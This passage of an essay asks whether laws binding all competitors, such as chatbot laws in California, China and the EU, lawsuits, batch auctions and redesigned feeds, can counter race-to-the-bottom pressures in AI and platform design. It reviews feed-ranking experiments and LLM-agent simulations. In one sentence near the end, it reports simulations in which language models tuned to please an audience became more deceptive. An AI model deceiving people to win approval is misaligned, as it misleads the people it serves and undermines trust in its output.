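Another reply is that the pressure depends on how close the rivals are. Askell and colleagues note that a leader far ahead of its rivals has less incentive to trade safety for speed. An insurer with most of the market could add two minutes per claim without worrying about the other four insurers. The race experiment supports this reply only weakly, because being ahead affected players' choices unevenly.

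O'Reilly's account of the platforms counts against it. Amazon, Google and Facebook had plenty of slack, and O'Reilly argues that they used it to extract economic rents, which are profits above what a firm could earn in a competitive market. He accepts that some rents are a fair reward for innovation, but objects that, as growth slowed, the leaders raised profits by showing users worse information and charging suppliers more to be seen. At the end of 2023, Amazon's online sales were growing by 9 per cent a year, its revenue from services to independent sellers by 20 per cent and its advertising revenue by 27 per cent. Amazon says that part of this reflects the independent sellers' growing sales.

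A leader therefore has more freedom than a struggling firm to be careful, but also to be careless, because its customers have fewer alternatives. Its choice depends partly on the people who run it. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to examine a bad case. They think that employees of AI companies care about how their products affect others, and add that assuming companies care only about profit can help make that true. An executive who has heard that rivals will punish any kindness may never check whether a 60-cent difference would lose her any customers.

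### Can a design create its own demand?

The objection assumes that customers' wishes are fixed and that firms compete to satisfy them. Verbeek's work on mediation gives a reason to doubt that the wishes are fixed, since products help to form them. Amazon's customers learned to trust the top result and kept trusting it after the reason for doing so had gone. A protective design might teach customers a better habit. If one insurer's refusal letters always set out the evidence, its claimants might come to expect this, and a letter without it from another company would start to look evasive.

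The first insurer would still have to pay to teach the public to expect more, and its rivals could then copy the letter. Cheap designs also shape what people expect. Customers who get a decision within a minute may come to regard a day's wait as poor service, even if the wait means that somebody is reading their file. Most of this influence will come from the most widely used designs, which are the ones that have already won the competition.

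Designs can also affect what people other than customers can demand. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside but note that their technical work could still help with them. Better methods of training AI systems to meet a given target would give governments "an affordance to regulate models to fuzzy specifications". The hypothetical planted-error test for claims handlers could do the same on a smaller scale. An insurance regulator who has seen a working test can ask each company for its result, instead of asking for fairness and getting only a promise.

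Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the bottom to a level most people accept. Microsoft seems to have reached a similar view about facial recognition. It called for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks, instead of just adding safeguards to its own products.

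## Compulsory design: laws that bind all competitors at once

Supporters of compulsory design want to do for screens and chatbots what regulation and liability have done for drugs. They argue that a protective design fails in the market mainly because a rival can gain by leaving it out, so lawmakers should require it of every competitor.

If an insurance regulator requires all five insurers to adopt the answer-first step, their premiums rise by about the same amount and no customer has a reason to switch. Binding all the insurers at once makes little difference for a step that costs 60 cents per policy, but it matters for expensive protections, such as employing enough handlers to read the files. Policyholders still pay for the protection, so the regulator has to judge whether it is worth the price.

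Compulsory design depends on inspection and penalties, because an insurer can also gain by quietly breaking the rule. On the invented figures, dropping the step saves it about $6 million a year. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $24 million (6 ÷ 0.25) to make obeying cheaper.

### Law acting through design

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supplied much of the theory in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes software. Law can act directly or through the other three. To get drivers to wear seat belts, a government can fine those who don't, but it can also run advertisements that make them feel foolish, subsidise insurance discounts for those who do, or require manufacturers to build cars that won't start until the driver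 buckles up.

The United States required seat-belt interlocks on cars of the 1974 model year, so that a car wouldn't start until the people in front had buckled up. The rule bound every carmaker, so none could gain an advantage by leaving the interlock out. But drivers hated it, and under pressure from voters Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974.

Lessig also worried that people may not notice when a government acts through architecture, and so may not know whom to hold responsible. A handler who finds the answer-first step tedious would probably blame the supplier. If the law required the step, the screen could display that fact, and she would know where to complain.

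Frischmann and Benesch distinguish friction that a company chooses from "friction-in-design regulation", in which the state requires either the friction itself or a result that friction is the best way to achieve. They remark that market incentives steer companies away from friction. Advertising law already counteracts those incentives. In Speculative Friction's *Cautionary Tales and Compliance*, Michael Atleson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that advertisers often have to act against their own interests to make a disclosure clear enough, for instance by making customers read something before they decide.

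### Would American courts allow it?

In the United States, companies are likely to challenge such rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to rules that depend on what people say. They apply intermediate scrutiny, which most laws survive, to content-neutral limits on the time, place or manner of speech, such as a ban on using megaphones at night. Frischmann and Benesch argue that many friction rules are content-neutral limits of this kind.

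The Supreme Court introduced the idea that government may regulate the time, place and manner of speech in 1941, when it upheld fines on Jehovah's Witnesses who had marched through Manchester, New Hampshire, without a parade licence. Under its later test, the government must justify the rule without reference to the content of the speech, tailor it narrowly to a significant public interest, and leave people ample other ways to communicate. In 1989 the Court applied this test to a New York rule that performers at public concerts had to use the city's own sound system and technician. It upheld the rule and held that the government need not choose the least restrictive means. This case is perhaps the closest to a design mandate, since the city prescribed the equipment.

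A compulsory ten-second delay before forwarding a message would have a good chance of passing this test, unlike a delay only for messages about vaccines, because it applies to every message and people can still send it. However, courts have treated some neutrally worded laws as content-based because legislators passed them to suppress a particular kind of speech. This is awkward for Frischmann and Benesch, who give disinformation as one reason for wanting friction. Legislators who justified a general delay by pointing to false stories about elections might lose the protection of its neutral wording.

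Companies could also argue that their design decisions are speech. Frischmann and Benesch accept that courts have protected some software features as speech, but they don't think the protection can cover every decision a company makes about its technology. They concede that, under prevailing views, courts would probably strike down a law requiring screen-time alerts or prompts before sharing. They argue for changing those views, but American lawmakers cannot yet rely on that argument.

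For chatbots, the distinction would probably favour rules about timing over rules about what the chatbot says. A compulsory pause after an hour applies whatever the user is discussing. A ban on telling users that the chatbot loves them depends on the content of the conversation, although lawmakers might defend it on other grounds, such as protecting children or preventing deception.

### What three governments require

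California was early to regulate companion chatbots, which give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in danger to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

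According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards, a technique familiar from slot machines. It also required regular third-party audits. Trade organisations including TechNet opposed that version, and the enacted law contains neither provision. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and some supporters withdrew. The law as passed lets companies compete for users' attention, provided they periodically interrupt minors.

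China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and address that competition more directly. They forbid providers to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They also ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that providers must give users who show signs of dependence a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use, and must let people leave a conversation without trying to keep them. App stores must check that a service has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

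Chinese companies had reason to act at the same time, as the theory predicts. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement. It is too early to know whether they will, and the word "excessively" in the rules leaves officials a lot of discretion.

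The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and leaves much of the design to them. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the European Commission's objections to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok already offered tools for managing screen time, but the Commission thought they did little because they were easy to dismiss and added only "limited friction". It wanted changes to the basic design, such as disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night. By this standard, California's three-hour reminder looks weak, since the law doesn't stop a teenager from dismissing it and carrying on.

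TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026). In September a spokesman said the Commission still had no satisfactory proposal that would let it close the Meta case (Eunews, 2026). By November the EU had also told TikTok to change its recommendation feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The Commission is trying to bind competitors through separate cases, and a platform gains time by contesting its own case.

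In China, the fine for a violation that harms someone's life or health is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so an order to stop the service is the more serious threat. The EU, by contrast, can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Even a small chance of a fine that size could outweigh the revenue from an endless feed.

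These laws don't apply to the insurers, because California exempts chatbots used only for customer service or a business's operations, and China exempts work assistants. Both governments were responding to emotional dependence and harm to children, not to claims handlers who approve drafts too quickly.

### Lawsuits over design

Courts can also make careless design expensive without prescribing a specific alternative. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, arguing that its product was defectively designed. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared at that stage to hold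 that the chatbot's output was speech.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. California's governor had signed the chatbot law about two weeks earlier, but that law requires only disclosures, reminders and safeguards, so it can't be the only reason for the change. The company also faced lawsuits, questions from regulators and bad publicity, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The case warns other chatbot companies of the legal risk but doesn't give them a clear standard to follow.

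Liability makes a firm bear more of the harm, but only if someone can trace the injury to the product and afford a lawyer. Garcia could read her son's conversations, but someone whose claim is refused usually can't see how long the handler looked at her file.

A much larger settlement came from lawsuits over social media. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial over harm to children, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the terms needed a judge's approval. Some of them depend on what Meta's competitors do, as Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026) sets out:

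| Term for teenage accounts | Meta alone | If rival platforms make comparable commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's apps | 60 minutes per app, and two hours across all of them |
| Meta's payments over ten years | About $11.7 billion | About $16.7 billion |

The states therefore obtained some protection from one firm and a promise of more if its rivals followed. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta would benefit from restrictions on its competitors, and its statement is not evidence of how many teenagers would move. But it made the appeal even though success would cost it another $5 billion, which suggests either that it takes the loss of users to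 rivals seriously or that it doubts those rivals will agree.

Critics think the settlement leaves too much of the design unchanged. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, told The Korea Times (*Time limits, midnight cutoff*, 2026) that it "allows Meta to define harm". Teenagers would have to choose to turn off autoplay, and messaging and long videos don't count towards the two hours. The limits restrict teenagers' time in the feed more than they change what the feed does.

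### How a mandate becomes a banner

Cookie consent is a well-known case of a compulsory design that went wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in 2018, set a demanding standard for consent, and websites need consent for most tracking cookies. Legally, Europeans gained much of what the value sensitive design researchers had tried to build into Mozilla. But each website designed its own banner, and many websites earned money from the tracking that visitors might refuse.

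Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the result in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), using consent banners from 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain, each made with one of the five most popular consent tools. They checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a deliberate action, rejecting all tracking had to be as easy as accepting it, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 per cent of the websites met all three, and about half had no button for rejecting everything.

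In an experiment, 40 people saw different consent banners as they browsed the web. Removing the reject button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, which gives websites a reason to leave the button out, as many do. The law added friction for visitors, who still had to click through something, but websites chose where to put that friction.

Better enforcement helped. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users needed several clicks to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. Google introduced a "reject all" button in Europe later that year. The complaint was precise, anyone could verify it by counting clicks, and the fine was large enough to matter to Google. Smaller websites had less reason to fear enforcement, and visitors who reject everything by habit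 still give the decision little thought.

The insurers could turn a law on human review into the same kind of formality. The GDPR restricts significant decisions that software makes on its own. A company can try to avoid the restriction by having a person approve each decision, although European regulators have warned that a token gesture isn't enough. An insurer whose handlers approve refusals in two seconds has a procedure that looks like review and an incentive to keep it. If the regulator required only "meaningful human oversight", most insurers would probably add a box for handlers to tick.

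### Removing the race

Some rules reduce what competitors gain by cutting corners, so inspectors have less to catch. The clearest proposal comes from financial markets, where high-frequency trading firms spend heavily to react to news slightly sooner than one another. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, describes a company that spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a message's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Faster microwave links soon made the cable obsolete for high-frequency trading.

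Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $100.00 when news raises their value to $100.10. She tries to withdraw the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, she succeeds one time in ten. Dealers allow for these losses by charging ordinary investors slightly more. Each firm has to buy speed because the others do. Budish and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2011, the duration of the typical price gap they studied between Chicago and New York fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit available from each gap stayed roughly the same.

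They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. Under these frequent batch auctions, the nine firms that want the dealer's shares have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.10. A firm with a speed advantage of *δ* can exploit it only if the news arrives in the last moments of an interval of length *τ*, which happens a fraction

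*δ* / *τ*

of the time. With an advantage of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, that is one time in a thousand. Spending $300 million on a cable would then make little sense, even for a firm that cared only about profit.

Exchanges could adopt this design without waiting for a law, but *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Robin Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why they may not. Exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they make much of their profit by selling speed, through faster data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. Auctions that made speed worthless would destroy this income, so the firms best placed to stop the race have a reason to let it continue. An exchange that went first might win business from the others, but once they copied it, they would all have lost the income from speed. The economists discuss measures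 lighter than a full mandate, such as temporarily protecting the first exchange to adopt the auctions from imitators.

The AI race differs from the trading race in several ways. A rule about the order in which exchanges process messages creates the trading race, and regulators already supervise the few exchanges that apply it. No single rule creates the race between AI companies, which compete through sales, hiring, investment and research. The size of the lead also matters. If a government allowed new AI models onto the market only twice a year, *δ* / *τ* would be one half for a developer three months ahead of its rival, so half the time that developer would still reach the market a full six months earlier. Investors gain almost nothing when a trade happens three milliseconds sooner, but patients might gain a good deal from a medical model that arrives six months sooner.

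The useful part of the analogy is trying to identify what the competitors are racing for. The insurers are competing for a place near the top of a price comparison site, which ranks them by premium. A regulator could require the site to show, beside each company's price, its rate of wrongful refusals in an independent sample of files. Insurers would then benefit from reading files, but only if customers looked at that rate.

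### Where the law stops

A law binds competitors only where someone can enforce it. This is a modest problem for insurance, because an insurer generally needs a licence where its customers live, but a harder one for chatbots, which people can use from anywhere. California's law covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. Latham & Watkins think China's rules probably don't extend to providers based abroad.

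Companies also offer different protections in different places. CNA's *After US settlement, EU says Meta must 'protect our kids too'* reported that, after Meta's American settlement, the European Commission asked the company for "at least equally good protection" for European children. The request was easier to make because Meta had already agreed to build the features for American teenagers. Competing governments have no such authority above them. If two armies are racing to deploy AI, neither country's parliament can bind both, so the countries would need a treaty that lets each check the other's compliance.

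Open-weight models create a different gap, because anyone can download the trained parameters, alter them and run the model without the original interface. Any protections built into that interface are then lost. Lawmakers can partly deal with this by placing the duty on whoever offers the service. An insurance regulator, for example, could still inspect an insurer's refusals if the insurer built its own claims assistant from a free model. The duty would not reach a person who runs a companion chatbot on her own computer. A few such people make little difference to structural risks from ordinary commercial use, but they matter far more if one user with a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

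Rules can also outlast the products lawmakers had in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may find it hard to tell which general-purpose chatbots fall under California's definition. A rule requiring the answer-first step would have the same trouble if insurers stopped showing handlers a draft and let the assistant settle small claims by itself, because no handler would be waiting for an answer that the rule could delay.

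Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying the required result. Meta's settlement does so for age checks, which may mistake no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Béjar, who disliked much of the agreement, approved of this part because it measures "effectiveness, not effort". An insurance regulator could similarly require every company to catch eight in ten planted errors by any method it chooses, such as a screen, a second reader or new software.

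Companies can cheat on results too. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An insurer that knew when the planted files were coming could tell its handlers to read carefully that week. The regulator would have to plant the faulty files itself, without warning, among real claims, so that neither the handlers nor the assistant could tell them apart.

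## Do changes for individual users change outcomes for society?

An insurer could pass an honest planted-error test while its claimants as a group gained nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer-first step prevents 25 wrongful refusals a month, each worth $500, which should leave claimants $12,500 better off. The step applies only to drafted refusals, and the managers' monthly claims budget stays the same. When payments rise, the managers ask the supplier to make the assistant's other offers slightly lower. If 500 claimants each receive $25 less than they are owed under their policies, the insurer recovers the $12,500. The handlers do catch more errors, so a trial that counted wrongful refusals would appear successful.

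Most of the evidence on whether gains for individual users carry over to society comes from social media, where researchers have changed what people see in their feeds and looked for effects on politics.

### How a gain for each user can disappear

In the insurance example, the harm moves to a part of the process that the design doesn't cover. Users can also adapt. When Facebook showed users fewer posts from their political allies, the users reacted to a larger share of the ones they still saw. Networks can re-form too, because a user who no longer gets recommendations for partisan accounts may still find them through her friends' reposts.

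Ordinary experiments are badly suited to catching this, because they change the product for some people and leave almost everyone else alone. Write *Y*(own, others) for a user's outcome, where the first term is the design she has and the second is the design everybody else has. An ordinary experiment estimates

*Y*(new, old) − *Y*(old, old),

which is her gain when she gets the new design and the people around her don't. A platform or government thinking of changing the design for everyone needs to know

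*Y*(new, new) − *Y*(old, old).

The difference between the two is *Y*(new, new) − *Y*(new, old), the effect on her of everyone else's change. In this sense an ordinary experiment is a form of the one-agent test, so it leaves out this structural effect, which can also be favourable. A teenager who gives up an app alone may lose touch with her friends, but if they all give it up together, she loses much less.

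### Five hundred simulated users

One way to study a change across all users at once is to simulate a whole platform. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave each of 500 simulated users a persona drawn from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, with an age, income, party, religion and interests. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose each user's actions. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. That user's timeline had ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and posts with many reposts were more likely to appear.

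Larooij and Törnberg ran this base model five times. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all users have the same number of followers and approaches 1 if one user has them all. It averaged 0.83, and the top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. They measured partisan sorting with the E–I index, the share of follow links that cross party lines minus the share that stay within a party. It averaged −0.84, so about 92 per cent of links stayed within a party. Users who were more partisan also tended to have slightly more followers. The correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower counts.

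They then tried six changes that reformers have proposed, again running each one five times.

| Change | What users saw | Followers of the most-followed user (203 in the base model) | Effect on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Strangers' posts, newest first | 56 | Follower Gini fell to 0.51, sorting did not fall, and extreme users gained influence |
| Downplaying dominant voices | More of the strangers' posts that few people had reposted | 132 | Inequality fell somewhat, with no measurable effect on sorting or extreme users' influence |
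| Boosting opponents | More posts from people with opposing politics | 188 | Little change |
| Bridging | More posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | Sorting index moved to −0.74, extreme users lost influence, and inequality rose slightly |
| Hiding statistics | No repost or follower counts | 190 | Little change, though users followed and reposted more |
| Hiding biographies | No profile when deciding whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

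The chronological feed spread attention more evenly because the platform no longer made popular posts more popular by continuing to show them. But it also strengthened the link between extremity and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest this may be because extreme posts stand out more against a neutral background.

They attribute the persistence of partisan sorting to how the network grows. People repost what they react to, which shows the original poster to the reposter's followers, some of whom then follow that person too. Emotional and partisan reactions therefore determine who becomes visible, regardless of what the platform recommends. Boosting opponents' posts changed little because users saw more of them but kept engaging with their own side.

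They conclude that the trouble may lie more in the architecture of social media than in its algorithms. They write that it appeared "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". This is too strong for the base model, in which reposts helped choose half of every timeline. The chronological feed is a better test, and its results are mixed. Removing the popularity ranking cut inequality sharply, so much of the inequality came from the algorithm, but partisan sorting remained, which fits their account.

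Larooij and Törnberg also describe their changes as upper bounds, because they made each one more extreme than a company would accept. But the four ranking changes affected only strangers' posts, which were half of the timeline, so a platform that reranked everything might achieve more. The bridging result is also a little better than it looks, since an index of −0.74 means that about 13 per cent of links crossed party lines, up from 8. However, one of the five base runs reached −0.74 without any change to the platform, and with only five runs of each version it's hard to tell a modest improvement from luck.

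The larger doubt is whether the simulated users behave like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that language models are black boxes with biases of their own, and that simulations like theirs are hard to check against real data. Their base model produced the same broad patterns with two other language models, but all three could share a bias. A language model prompted with a Republican persona may act more partisan than a real Republican would. Data on real Facebook users give some reason to suspect this. In 2020 the median American user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources and 15 per cent from the other side, a ratio of a little over three to one. The simulated users followed like-minded accounts over opposing ones at a ratio of about eleven to one. This comparison is only suggestive, because seeing posts is different from following accounts and Facebook friends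 include relatives.

### Putting news at the top

A second simulation had much more hopeful results. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get people to engage with reliable news. Its 13,835 agents, also running on GPT-4o-mini, browsed feeds of 40 real posts from X in each of 20 rounds. In the ordinary feed, news received 1.1 per cent of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Adding two news posts to each feed raised this to 7.6 per cent, and adding four raised it to 12 per cent. Adding two and placing them first and third in the feed raised it to 40.8 per cent.

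This doesn't contradict Larooij and Törnberg, because the two simulations measure different things. Li and colleagues counted agents' clicks on the content the platform showed them. Larooij and Törnberg looked at the network that formed after users had reacted to one another for thousands of steps. In Li's simulation, the system generated each feed at random and an agent's clicks did not change what any other agent saw, so users could not adapt to one another and no network could re-form. It was closer to 13,835 single-user experiments than to a model of a society. A platform could still be just as divided even if its users clicked on far more news.

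The 40.8 per cent is uncertain even as a measure of clicks. In the ordinary feed, 70 per cent of the agents' engagement went to the first three posts, and a post in first place did equally well whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll down it, whereas a language model processes the whole feed as one text and may give extra weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the result.

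Li and colleagues had a better check for the simpler change of adding news. In an earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues, real YouTube users whose recommendations contained more news watched more of it. To compare these users with simulated agents, Li and colleagues divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed. The result was 1.36 for the real users, 1.33 for agents with two extra posts and 1.11 for agents with four. These figures are quite close, although watching a video and liking a post are different behaviours. They suggest that simulated users can be a fair guide to what one person does with one feed. They don't show that a crowd of simulated users behaves like a society, which is harder to get right and is what matters for structural risk.

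### Experiments on real feeds

The largest early experiments on real people took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta let outside academics work with its staff to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. The academics had the final say over what they published. The best-documented of these experiments is *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which followed 23,377 Facebook users for three months. It cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of the treated group's feed. This had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of different parties.

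Several things limited the change. Most of the space went to sources that leaned neither way, so posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median American user saw, so even a large change to the feed made only a small change to the political content she saw. The treated users also became more likely to comment on or share the like-minded posts that remained. However, the researchers found no sign in users' own reports that they made up the difference by turning to like-minded media outside Facebook.

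The other experiments from the project gave similar results. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Another study hid reshared posts from some of its roughly 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Those users saw much less political news, but Princeton SPIA (2023) reports no change in polarisation in either study. Cunningham (2023) complained that discussion of such experiments gives far too little attention to what they add to existing knowledge and to the overall balance of evidence.

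Later researchers worked without the platforms' cooperation, using browser extensions that rearrange a feed as it loads. Nyhan's team had reduced posts from like-minded sources, whatever the posts contained. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead targeted hostile content. A language model scored political posts on X for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked those with at least four. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds altered only in the last seven.

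For one group, the extension pushed the marked posts far down the feed, and these people ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds were unchanged. A second group saw more hostile posts and ended 2.48 degrees cooler. Both results are statistically significant but imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but not when asked after the experiment. A 2024 version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know how long the warmth lasted.

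*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, except those in a control group. Each altered feed used one of five algorithms, which favoured constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or reliable news. Taken together, the algorithms reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, and lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations.

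| Experiment | People and time | Change to the feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, three months | A third less from like-minded sources | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues, reduced exposure | 727 X users, one week | 91 per cent less hostile partisan content | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, increased exposure | 529 X users, one week | 23 per cent more hostile partisan content | 2.48 degrees cooler towards the other party |
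| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, six months | More constructive posts or more news | Warmth gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person with an ordinary feed about 50.8 per cent of the time. Nyhan's team could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so the studies don't strictly conflict, although Nyhan's sample should have been large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about this size. The figures of 1.5 and 2.11 degrees aren't directly comparable, because Piccardi measured warmth towards the other party, while part of Stray's narrower gap came from people cooling towards their own.

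Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarisation in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 points a year, so their algorithms undid about two and a half years of the increase. The arithmetic is right, but people worry about polarisation mostly because of what it may lead to, such as political violence or a refusal to accept election results. The algorithms had no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other side, though they did raise general trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100. Scholars also disagree about whether warmer feelings towards the other party make people more committed to democracy.

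Users in the experiment reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Average time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* quotes Stray as saying the team doesn't know why X was different.

### When everyone's feed changes

None of these experiments changed a whole platform. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the 2020 studies left out general equilibrium effects, such as how a ranking algorithm changes what people post. The participants in Nyhan's study were a small fraction of the 231 million people who used Facebook in the United States each month, so politicians and newspapers had no reason to write differently for them.

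Stray and colleagues accept that their design can't measure effects on society either, but they expect that a platform that adopted such an algorithm would reduce polarisation by more than 1.5 degrees. Less polarised users tend to share posts that are less polarising, so each person's change should improve their friends' feeds. Journalists and politicians who want attention would also have a reason to write more constructively if constructive posts did better. And the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones.

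This is plausible, but other outcomes are possible. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a research review, describes how people seeking status reproduce whatever behaviour an algorithm rewards, and how little control Facebook's engineers had over the results when they changed what their algorithm rewarded. A campaign team could learn to write posts that score well for compassion but are just as divisive as before. El and Zou's simulations, in which language models tuned to please an audience became more deceptive, suggest that software could learn this too. Nobody in the browser-extension experiments had the time or a reason to try this.

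Researchers could get closer to an answer by experimenting on whole markets. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, does this with news feeds. Posts drop out of its feed within 48 hours, so the researchers can run many short contests for attention. They plan to measure how far a few outlets dominate under each ranking design, and how much the outlets' shares differ between parallel versions of the same market. A survey of users would miss both, because they are properties of the market rather than of any individual user. The researchers expect that designs which reduce domination may make success less predictable.

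### From feeds to AI assistants

Some differences between feeds and AI assistants make redesign more promising for assistants, and others make it less promising. A claims handler doesn't follow other handlers, and her decisions don't determine which files her colleagues see. This removes the loop that kept Larooij and Törnberg's users in partisan clusters, so the disappointing results from social media are weak evidence against redesigning the claims screen.

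Many of the harms in the insurance case also simply add up. If handlers at the five insurers prevent 100 wrongful refusals between them, and nothing else changes, there are 100 fewer in the market. The effects of speed bumps add up in roughly this way, as did those of the British switch to opt-out pensions. But workers could respond to the pension switch by saving less elsewhere, so participation is easier to change than wealth.

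Other outcomes depend on how people's choices combine, and for these a trial on single users can point in the wrong direction. In an online experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser offered some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative and enjoyable, especially if the writer was not very creative to begin with. But the stories were also more alike than those written without the model's ideas, so readers as a group got less variety.

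The same could happen with claims. Suppose the assistant makes every handler more accurate on average but is poor at judging thatched cottages. If all five insurers use it, they will wrongly refuse the same claims. With different suppliers, a cottage owner could switch to an insurer whose assistant judged thatch better. A trial at any one insurer would show the improvement in accuracy but would not measure the loss of alternatives.

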